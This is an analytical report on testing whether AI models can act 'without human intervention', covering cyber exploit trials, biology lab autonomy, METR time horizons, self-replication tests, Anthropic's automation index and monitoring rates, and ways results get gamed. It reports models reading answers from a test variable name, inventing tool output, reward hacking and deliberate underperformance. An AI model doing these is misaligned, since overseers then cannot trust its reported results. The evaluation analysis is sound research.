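A tester needs 59 failures in a row to show that the true success rate is below 5%, or 29 successes in a row to show that it is above 90%. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 29 runs would cost about $12,400, which a developer can afford. For tests on real software, like OpenAI's, the time experts need to supervise the runs and report the flaws may limit testing more than money does.

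Decisions about which runs to count can change the bounds. If AISI had treated GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run as a failure, the result would have been 11 of 12, and the lower bound would have dropped from 76% to 66%. Leaving it out is reasonable because the fault had nothing to do with the model. But a tester should write the rule for interrupted runs in advance, because it can be tempting to blame infrastructure for a failure after seeing the result.

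These calculations assume comparable, independent trials, and none of the tests quite meets that assumption. The seven Elite challenges are different systems. If they all require a skill that Astra lacks, the true rate on them could be close to zero, and more attempts would not help. If some are much easier than others, a single rate wouldn't describe them well.

Zero Energy has the opposite limitation. Its runs are comparable because they all took place on the same network, with the same router mistake and missing protections. Twelve successes are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably defeat that network, but they provide only one example of how it performs against well-defended company networks in general, and repeating the attack would not add another. An assessor should therefore report the number of runs and the number of distinct targets separately.

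### The words that the tests leave open

The best-supported part of OpenAI's exploit condition is "without human intervention". Apart from the doubt about OpenAI's message log, both the kernel test and Zero Energy fit a fairly demanding reading of that phrase. They provide weaker evidence for the rest of the condition, which requires exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems".

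"Many" has no number attached. OpenAI's expert-led test produced exploits for two hardened targets, which would be hard to call many. Adding the zero-days from Sandbox Bench and FrontierCyber could give a much larger total, but it would include targets with weaker defences. Both counts are defensible, so an assessor should publish the list of targets along with the total.

"Hardened" means different things in different tests. OpenAI first ran Astra against a browser build with protections missing, AISI describes Zero Energy as hardened although some Windows protections were off, and Irregular reserves "fully hardened" for targets that Astra never defeated. A developer could remove most of this uncertainty by listing, before the test, the protections that must be active and the latest acceptable date for security updates. It would still have to decide whether live defenders are part of a target's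 defences. They don't appear in OpenAI's wording, but most companies with valuable secrets would rely on them.

"All severity levels" is the least tested phrase. Security specialists commonly grade flaws from low to critical by how much damage an attacker could do with them. Irregular's examples range from a phone app that could alter text messages it was only allowed to read, to a flaw that gives an attacker control of a database server. These examples suggest a range of severity, but neither Irregular nor OpenAI breaks Astra's results down by grade. A sensible reading of the phrase is that the model's exploits must extend to the most severe grade, since a literal reading would exclude a model that produced only the most dangerous exploits, which can't be what OpenAI wants. The browser and kernel results are reasonable evidence that Astra's exploits extend that far.

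The campaign condition avoids two of these problems because it does not depend on the word "many" or on severity levels. It requires a model to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" against hardened targets from a high-level goal. Zero Energy fits this well, because the models received only an objective and developed new techniques to reach it. It is doubtful whether their work was "end-to-end", since the router mistake spared them part of it. AISI could test that by correcting the router and running the same models again.

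## Testing the same idea in biology

A model can attack a computer network entirely by issuing commands, but biological work also requires a person or a machine to handle liquids and cells. The work takes materials and tacit skill (know-how that people pick up by doing it), so testing a model without human help requires a laboratory whose equipment the model can control. If the test fails, the cause could be the model, the robot or a bad batch of reagents.

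Success would be a bigger problem, because a full test of OpenAI's laboratory condition would end with a real dangerous agent. A cyber tester can break into a copy of a network and then delete the copy. The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing or producing biological weapons, and many countries also make this a crime for individuals. The convention has an exception for protective work, but even if it covered the test, the test would be no safer.

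Testers therefore use substitutes that each leave out part of what the clause describes: prediction problems on a computer, harmless organisms, simulated laboratories, and people who follow a model's advice.

### The four tests behind OpenAI's decision

OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at High for biology and chemistry but not at Critical. To assess the Critical threshold, OpenAI relied on four tests in which the model had to predict results that laboratories had already measured.

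| Test | What the model predicts | Best score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAV packaging | How well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| SHP2 function | How single changes to a human protein affect its activity | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | How well test viruses that can't reproduce enter cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Phage co-evolution | Which mutations will appear next in a virus that infects bacteria and in its host's DNA | 12.58 (lower is better) | 9.40 |

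The AAV score measures how well the model ranks the variants, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The SHP2 score reflects how much of the variation in activity the model predicts. The phage score is a penalty that grows when the model gives a low probability to mutations that then occur. The coronavirus and phage figures come from a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which rarely refuses requests. Astra itself did slightly worse, scoring 0.42 on the coronavirus test and 13.13 on the phage test.

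Astra missed all four thresholds, but none of the tests measures the laboratory condition. The model never operates equipment, obtains a material, recovers from a failed experiment or makes anything, so even a perfect score would not show whether it needs a technician. OpenAI describes the tasks as proxies for biological design, which makes them more relevant to the expert condition, where the result must be a novel threat.

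The thresholds are also uncertain. OpenAI found them difficult to set for three of the tests, and chose preliminary values after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell far short of the threshold on coronavirus cell entry, but it would have crossed the AAV threshold if that had been modestly lower. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529 on AAV packaging and 0.43 on cell entry, so those tests show no improvement comparable to the large gain in cyber ability between the two models.

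A model can also score low for reasons other than inability. In one test that OpenAI is retiring, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told that exactly one would. Astra scored 0%, while Sol scored 7.6%. If credit required naming only the correct candidate, picking one at random each time would score about 20%. Astra's result may therefore reflect how it handled the question more than what it knows about proteins. OpenAI also noticed that some interim versions of the model had worked out the number of binders from a variable name in the test software.

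OpenAI's tests for the High tier come closer to practical skill. They consist of written questions about laboratory know-how and failed experiments, and Astra passed the indicative threshold on three of the four. It passed the tacit-knowledge test only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which raised its score from 63% to 90%, against a threshold of 80%. A model can also explain why an experiment failed without being able to carry one out.

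### Whether one failed step rules out the whole cycle

OpenAI hypothesises that reaching Critical involves several bottlenecks, including "creative ideation and novel pathogen design". It tests the design bottleneck, finds that Astra falls short, and concludes that the model is not Critical. This reasoning is attractive because a tester can rule out a dangerous process by examining one harmless part of it, but it works only if every route to the threshold needs that part and nothing the model can use would supply it.

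The first requirement isn't met for part of the laboratory condition. Either a regulated or a novel agent satisfies that condition, and a regulated agent that already exists doesn't have to be designed. Poor scores on novel design therefore can't rule out that a model could make a known agent by itself. The bottleneck in making one is practical work, which OpenAI's four Critical tests don't cover. The limits of current laboratory robots are better evidence than the prediction scores that Astra doesn't meet this part of the condition.

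Meeting the second requirement depends partly on tools. OpenAI's wording allows a model to be "connected to tools and equipment", so a specialised program for biological design counts as part of the system. In OpenAI's AAV test, the model received data from a protein language model, and in the phage test it could run several specialist biological models. The scores therefore already reflect some help from such tools, and the objection applies only to tools that OpenAI left out.

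A model may be able to rebuild a missing tool. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra for OpenAI, asked it to reproduce biological AI models from published papers. Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol on the same six tasks. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) warns that this ability could undermine safeguards that depend on keeping a tool private.

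Models given a tool don't always use it well. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tested fifteen models on work with protein design tools, and many sometimes invented a tool's output instead of running the tool. People scored 0.86 on hands-on tool use but only 0.55 on planning, where Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.88. The best models in the study are considerably older than Astra, so the results are a poor guide to current ability, but they show that testers should score planning and execution separately.

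Experiments can also take the place of prediction. OpenAI values good predictions because they reduce trial and error, but an automated laboratory makes trial and error cheaper. A model that predicts poorly could test more candidates, or pay an outside laboratory to test them. On a literal reading, the outside laboratory staff's work would still count as human intervention.

An assessor can check the inference with a harmless task by giving the model the answer to the bottleneck step and seeing whether it completes the rest. If it does, the determination depends on that step alone, and any new tool that supplies the answer could change the determination. If the model still fails, there is at least one other bottleneck, and the determination is more secure.

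### What people still do in laboratories run by AI

OpenAI has used the words of its own clause loosely when describing laboratory work. Its *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project with the start-up Red Queen Bio in which GPT-5 made a routine method for joining and copying DNA 79 times more efficient. OpenAI wrote that the work ran with "no human intervention", although scientists carried out the experiments and uploaded the data. The phrase makes sense there because OpenAI wanted to show that the ideas came from the model. If the laboratory condition were read the same way, a model could meet it without controlling any equipment.

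Other projects give AI more of the physical work. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the company Ginkgo Bioworks. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents plan and run DNA experiments. In *WetRobo*, Oikawa, Endo and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent write programs for a robot arm in biology laboratories, and in *LabApprentice*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026) did the same in materials chemistry. People chose the goal in all four projects.

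| Project | What the AI did | Materials and setup | Problems that people dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Queen Bio | Proposed changes and learned from the results | Scientists did the bench work | Not reported |
| Ginkgo | Designed experiments and interpreted data; robots ran them | Staff prepared, loaded and unloaded supplies | Solutions that formed solids or that the machines dispensed imprecisely |
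| AutoDNA | Planned experiments and ran the instruments | People built the laboratory, prepared reagents and restocked | A few equipment failures |
| WetRobo | Wrote and ran programs for the arm | Researchers assembled the equipment | Not reported |
| LabApprentice | Wrote and ran programs for the arm and instruments | An operator refilled vessels and moved cables | Spills, faults and a cracked dish |

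In the Ginkgo project, GPT-5 designed 480 plates of experiments in six months and cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram. It needed little help with design. Buntz (2026) reports in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that only two of the plates had fundamental design flaws, although software checked each design before the robots ran it.

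The staff did more than chores. When results varied too much, they reformulated several solutions and tested them by hand. They also bought reagents that GPT-5 had suggested, and improved the cell extract and the DNA used in the reactions. The biggest gain came after they had improved the extract and DNA and had also given GPT-5 internet access, analysis tools and the paper describing the record it was meant to beat, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. The $422 figure comes from reactions in small tubes, a format that staff ran by hand, according to Smith and colleagues.

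Robots still struggle with simple movements. Oikawa and colleagues gave OpenAI's coding agent three tasks: lifting the lid of a dish, taking the cap off a bottle and opening an incubator door. The agent took 49 minutes to first grip the cap in one laboratory and 62 minutes in another, and it opened the door only in the second. A robot can also finish an experiment but get worse results. Red Queen Bio's robot reproduced most of the relative improvement that people had measured with a GPT-5 protocol, but its experiments yielded about a tenth as many bacterial colonies. A tester who records only whether the robot finished would miss that difference.

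Xu and colleagues kept the most useful record of human help. They logged each request the agent made to the operator, the reason for it, how long the agent waited, and any "intervention", which they define as work beyond answering a request. Their 18 runs included 42 requests but only one intervention. Thirteen runs met all their success criteria, and in six of those the agent made no requests.

Whether the longest run qualifies depends on the definition. The agent spent four hours making and measuring a conductive gel, and the log records no interventions. But the agent made six requests, four of them to move a cable, and waited 21 minutes for the operator. The run fails the strict rule but probably meets the no-expertise rule, provided that the operator's one check of the bench or a measurement took no special knowledge. The researchers also corrected the agent's written notes between runs,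 which would not appear in the log of a single run.

### What novices gained from AI

With robots this limited, a human at a bench is still most likely to carry out a model's instructions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of that arrangement. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked without human guidance on five tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

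Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within chance. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, but chance could explain that gap too. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps even when they didn't finish.

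The trial can't rule out a substantial benefit because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The task was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, since the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials and nobody had to join the steps into one continuous process. But participants could work only during four-hour sessions, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work.

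Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, including on which DNA fragments to use. The novices' lack of practical skill was therefore not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, which suggests that newer models could do better, so the trial is weak evidence about what someone could do with Astra.

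Researchers disagree about how much of an obstacle inexperience is. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue from their own and colleagues' laboratory experience that the simplest routes to misuse need only foundational skills. The trial supports both sides. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, a skill the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks.

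AI helps novices much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biosecurity-related computer tasks as those with only the internet. A developer that tests only computer tasks could therefore overestimate how much a model helps in the laboratory. These studies are relevant to OpenAI's High threshold but don't test the laboratory condition, because a person does all the physical work.

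### Whether automation removes the person

So far, robots and hired laboratories have mostly moved people to other parts of the process. People still prepare the reagents, restock the machines and repair them, sometimes remotely, as the title *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) suggests. Claims of autonomy can obscure this work. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a robotic system that studies yeast with "minimal human intervention", a phrase that doesn't specify which tasks people still do.

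Whether the move matters depends on why the human was important. If the human supplied scarce skill, hiring a laboratory can remove that barrier even though many people still work there. Turner notes that human expertise supports AutoDNA even when the person requesting an experiment has none. If the human was important as someone who could refuse, laboratory staff could still turn down suspicious work, but only if they can tell what it is for. A technician who loads numbered tubes into a machine may not have that information.

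*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a definition of laboratory autonomy that counts the "mandatory human decision gates" in an experiment, meaning interventions without which the normal work can't continue. It excludes monitoring, emergency stops and the limits that people set at the start. Assessors could reasonably disagree about whether to count a technician who loads a plate, because the step is mandatory but requires no decision.

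Newer tests come closer to the laboratory condition. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes an OpenAI model writing and executing a protocol that assembled DNA on a liquid-handling robot. In OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes the closest test, an exploratory one in OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2. The research group Sequitur measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out on its own, using three harmless organisms as stand-ins. This tests the right ability, but a simulation may leave out the spills, jams and faulty reagents that require a person to step in.

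A better test would run the same kind of harmless workflow in a real automated laboratory, from the first plan to a finished and verified product. Staff would stock the laboratory beforehand and follow a script that allows only listed chores. A log would record each human act, the skill it required, how long the model waited, and whether the person knew the purpose of the work. Repeating the test in a second laboratory would show how far the result depends on one set of machines. Success would not prove that the model could make a dangerous agent, which might need materials that suppliers restrict and containment that an ordinary laboratory lacks. But a failure would show which step still needed a person, which the prediction tests can't show.

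## Measuring human involvement in AI research and long tasks

Most AI research happens on computers, and the companies that do it record much of the work. An assessor can therefore measure human involvement by giving a model test tasks without help, or by examining what people and models did in their ordinary work. By late 2026, the best models had nearly reached the limit of what the best-known test could measure, but people still took part in every kind of research work that Anthropic measured, according to its records.

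### METR's time horizon

METR rates models by their time horizon, the length of task a model can complete without help at a given success rate. "Length" means how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

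On METR's curve, each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by the same factor. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and its odds halve with each doubling. It then succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 67% of two-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is one hour, so someone who can accept at most one failure in five would need to give it tasks much shorter than four hours.

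A four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works alone for four hours, because METR finds that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tests also differ from ordinary use. In a passage quoted on the website Ftrain, Anthropic contrasts METR's evaluation, which has no human interaction, with Anthropic's own records of how people use Claude Code.

Nobody guides the model during a run, so a success meets the strict counting rule, but people contribute before and after. METR's staff choose a harness using a separate set of practice tasks and adjust it to remove spurious failures. Afterwards, they check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where a model earns credit without doing the task as intended, and restart runs when the infrastructure breaks.

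The largest human contribution is defining the task. Someone has already decided what needs doing and how a computer can check for success, which is often the hard part of research. METR compares its tasks to work that a new hire or freelancer could do with little knowledge of the project.

Automatic scoring can also miss work that a person would have to finish. METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet real software issues, and its code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them. METR reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and found none ready to merge. Newer models also fell short in a November 2026 trial described in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which gave six models tasks from the group's own work. None of them, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the group's standard for an employee.

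### Where the time horizon stands now

METR can locate a model's horizon only if its tasks include some that the model usually fails. By early 2026 it was running out of such tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that the suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR's 95% confidence interval for that model's horizon ran from about 5 to 66 hours. Understanding AI, a newsletter, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Many of the human completion times for the longest tasks are also estimates, because nobody has timed an expert doing those tasks.

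METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the expanded suite nearly saturated. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that the model could work for "at least" 16 hours. Stronger models have come out since, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

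This suite therefore could not test a 40-hour threshold, and a reported horizon near the suite's limit is best read as a minimum. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to calibrate. If a task takes a month of full-time work, timing three experts on it requires about 480 hours of paid labour (3 × 160).

### Self-replication

Self-replication tests check whether a model could obtain computing power, copy its own files there and keep running without human help. The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, from April 2025, divides this into 20 groups of tasks. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of them, but the institute counted a task as passed if any of ten attempts worked. Under that rule, a model with a 7% chance of success per attempt would pass about half the time (1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52).

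Models at that time struggled to pass the identity checks that some service providers require and to set up copies that would last. Those results are a poor guide to models that can break into hardened networks, which might take over servers instead of renting them. But they do illustrate a difficulty with the human-absence clause, because a person could remove a major obstacle in a minute by lending the model an identity document, without supplying any skill.

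### Anthropic's index of its own research

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research Claude does. According to IT之家, the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, including 378 at the most specific level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned it an automation level on Epoch AI's scale.

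The grader rated 26% of the work in August as led by Claude (AL4, where people supervise and correct), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 (close collaboration) or above, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Anthropic will publish the measures regularly.

These percentages depend on how much weight each category has. If the 378 categories counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them, but those 98 might account for far more or less than 26% of researchers' time. Written records can also omit human work. If a researcher decides on an experiment over lunch and then asks Claude to run it, the records may show only the request, and Claude may appear to have led a task whose main idea came from a person.

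Using one Claude model to check another gives limited protection against errors, because both may misread a situation in the same way. The hardest judgement is between AL3 and AL4, which depends on whether people are directing the work or only supervising it, and the 26% figure depends on that judgement. It is unclear whether the index is more likely to be too low or too high. In Anthropic's earlier study of individual actions, Claude sometimes identified a human where there was none, which would make the index too low, but missing conversations would make it too high.

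Anthropic could test this by having two people who know the work rate a random sample of categories without seeing Claude's answers, then publishing how often all three agreed, with separate figures for the AL3–AL4 boundary. Without such a comparison, the rise since February is more trustworthy than the exact level, because a steady bias in the ratings is unlikely to explain an increase from less than 1% to 26%. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and they could do this comparison.

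The index measures who does the work, and Anthropic reports separately on how that work is monitored. According to IT之家, an automatic monitor examined more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and a person reviews the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000. Researchers may see much more in their own sessions. Claude could thus need frequent human help with research while its oversight is mostly automatic.

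### OpenAI's delegated tasks

OpenAI measures how often agents succeed at tasks its researchers give them. In November, OpenAI estimated that in October agents had completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) specifies that these were "delegated" tasks, which matters when comparing OpenAI's figure with Anthropic's. If a researcher has 100 such tasks and delegates 40, and agents finish 46% of those, agents have completed about 18 of the 100.

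Researchers' choice of which tasks to delegate can also shift the trend. As they learn what agents do well, they will delegate more of those tasks, and the success rate will rise even if the model hasn't changed. As models improve, researchers may instead delegate harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI had already noticed in September that delegation of longer and higher-level tasks was becoming more common.

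*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. If a project needed one task of each kind and the outcomes were independent, agents would complete both without help about 20% of the time (0.79 × 0.25). A person would usually still have to step in, even though agents could do most of the monitoring alone.

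Other OpenAI measures give a different impression of how much people contribute. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, so people accounted for about 24% of total workdays (1 ÷ 4.1). But high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and OpenAI says people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Researchers also asked each other for technical help less often. Posts in a main support channel fell, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. A count of interventions would miss this change because it records how often researchers steer agents, not how often they ask colleagues for help.

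### How Anthropic came to meet its threshold

Anthropic's automated research threshold is met if AI fully substitutes for the company's researchers or if the company expects its rate of progress to double. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It cited its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than … what we have observed from current models".

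METR had argued for months that Anthropic was paying too little attention to the acceleration of AI research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI had fully automated it. METR also thought that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see.

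In August, Anthropic published another risk report, which said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less certain. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

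METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The two judgments are compatible because the review treats the threshold as an early warning, and models should cross such a threshold while the risk is still low.

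### METR's evidence and what Anthropic redacted

From 12 August to 29 October, METR investigated the acceleration at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

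Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The published benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

| Basis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
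| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 times |

Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well results from tasks with clear answers apply to more complex work. AP (2026) omitted this caveat when it summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

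The comparison also depends on the starting period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models began to appear. METR's earlier period therefore consists almost entirely of fast growth, which makes a further doubling more impressive. But the 2024 jump shows that the pace of progress can nearly double because of a new training method. A faster pace alone doesn't show that AI is doing the research, which is why Anthropic's condition also mentions automation as a plausible cause.

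METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the recent acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier rate (1 + 0.8 × 1). Anthropic's condition doesn't require AI to account for the entire doubling, so a figure of 1.8 would not by itself keep the company below the threshold.

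Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the details could accelerate other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and show where a redaction mattered, but it acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa reports. The redactions especially affect the forecast. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

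### Whether acceleration came before people left

Anthropic's announcement shows that a developer can meet the threshold while people are still doing much of the research. It doesn't prove that progress had doubled, because expecting it to double was enough to meet the threshold. Whether progress can actually double while people are still doing much of the research depends on how strongly it responds to faster work.

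If people still do a share *h* of the work, research labour can speed up by a factor of at most 1/*h*, as with attackers' labour. People could therefore still be doing up to half of the work when labour speed has doubled. Progress will usually speed up by less than labour does. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes an earlier claim by Anthropic that doubling progress would take about ten times the productivity gain the company was observing. The article puts the gain implied by Anthropic's claim at roughly 40 times, and its own guess is about five times.

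| View of what doubles progress | Labour speed-up needed | Largest share people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is the only limit (illustration) | 2 times | 50% |
| Redwood Research's guess | About 5 times | 20% |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, as Redwood Research reads it | About 40 times | 2.5% |

If Anthropic's earlier estimate was right, people would be almost out of the process by the time progress doubled, and its two conditions would be met at nearly the same time. If Redwood Research is right, the doubling would come much sooner. Informal polls at Anthropic fall between these figures. In October, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people are poor judges of their own speed.

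Claude led 26% of the work in August, according to the automation index. Even if that work had taken people no time, labour would have moved only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Any larger gain would have to come mainly from tasks that people and Claude still shared. This calculation assumes that the index reflects researchers' time, but it fits what staff told METR. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. Staff also described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training, so the balance may have shifted between August and October.

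AI therefore probably sped up Anthropic's research considerably while people still took part in all of it. The evidence that it had doubled the pace by October is weaker, because METR's interval extends well below two and its strongest evidence is not public. But Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the company had already crossed its acceleration threshold.

The forecast was cautious only in that Anthropic acted before confirming a doubling. In August it privately estimated a speed-up of close to two times, while some informed outsiders had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. An assessor who looked only for fully autonomous work would have found none in August, even though Anthropic privately thought it plausible that its rate of progress had more than doubled.

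## How a result can be gamed

A test result can make a model look more or less dependent on people than it is. A developer close to a threshold that would halt its work benefits if the model seems to need help, though one with a product to sell may prefer it to look autonomous. Many distortions are accidental, caused, for example, by too short a time limit or a helpful note an engineer left in the test harness. A reviewer usually doesn't need to establish motive, because accidental and deliberate distortions leave the same traces.

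| Distortion | Model looks | Trace | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nominal human in the process | Less autonomous | Approvals within seconds and hardly any refusals | Plant bad proposals and count how many the person stops |
| Weak elicitation | Less autonomous | Runs that hit the limit while still making progress | Raise the budget, or let an outsider supply the harness |
| Trivial help counted as involvement | Less autonomous | A log with only restarts and "continue" | Resume from just before the help and withhold it |
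| Targets too hard to beat | Less autonomous | Zero scores for every model | Add easier targets |
| Expert work hidden in the harness | More autonomous | Late edits, or tools that suit only one target | Freeze the harness before anyone picks the target |
| A favourable choice of target | More autonomous | No record of the targets considered | Let an outsider draw targets from a list |
| Answers in the supplied material | More autonomous | Use of facts that the model never worked out | Read the transcripts and repeat with fresh material |
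| Discarded runs | More autonomous | Gaps in the run numbers | Match the runs to computing bills |

### Making a model look as if it needs people

A time limit that looks reasonable in a test plan can decide the result. GPT-6 Astra needed 29 hours for its first browser exploit, so a tester who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. On the Zero Energy range, Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours, and a 40-hour limit would have turned at least six of its eleven successes into failures. A reviewer can ask for the success rate at half the time limit and at the full limit. If the rate is still rising at the end, a longer limit would probably have produced more successes. Models can also underperform on tests, and OpenAI prescribes either better elicitation or a conservative upper bound on the result when this happens.

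Trivial help matters most under a literal reading of "without human intervention", because a single message from a person, such as "continue", then disqualifies a run. A developer that wants to stay below the threshold could let its staff send such messages freely. If the tester saved the state of the run, a reviewer can restart it ten times from just before the message and leave the message out. If the model finishes nine of those ten runs, it hardly needed the message. This check works only in a closed laboratory, since nobody can return a real company's network to an earlier state.

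Very hard targets can hide progress. If Irregular had run only its Elite challenges, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would have looked equally weak, although Astra solved far more of the full set. A reviewer should also ask whether a skilled person working with the model can beat the target. If they fail together too, the model's failure alone doesn't show that human help was what it lacked.

### Nominal humans and data protection law

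A nominal human is formally part of a process but has no real influence on its outcome. If an employee approves each of a model's 400 commands after a two-second glance, this adds about 13 minutes of human time to a run that may last all day, and the company can then describe the attack as human-supervised.

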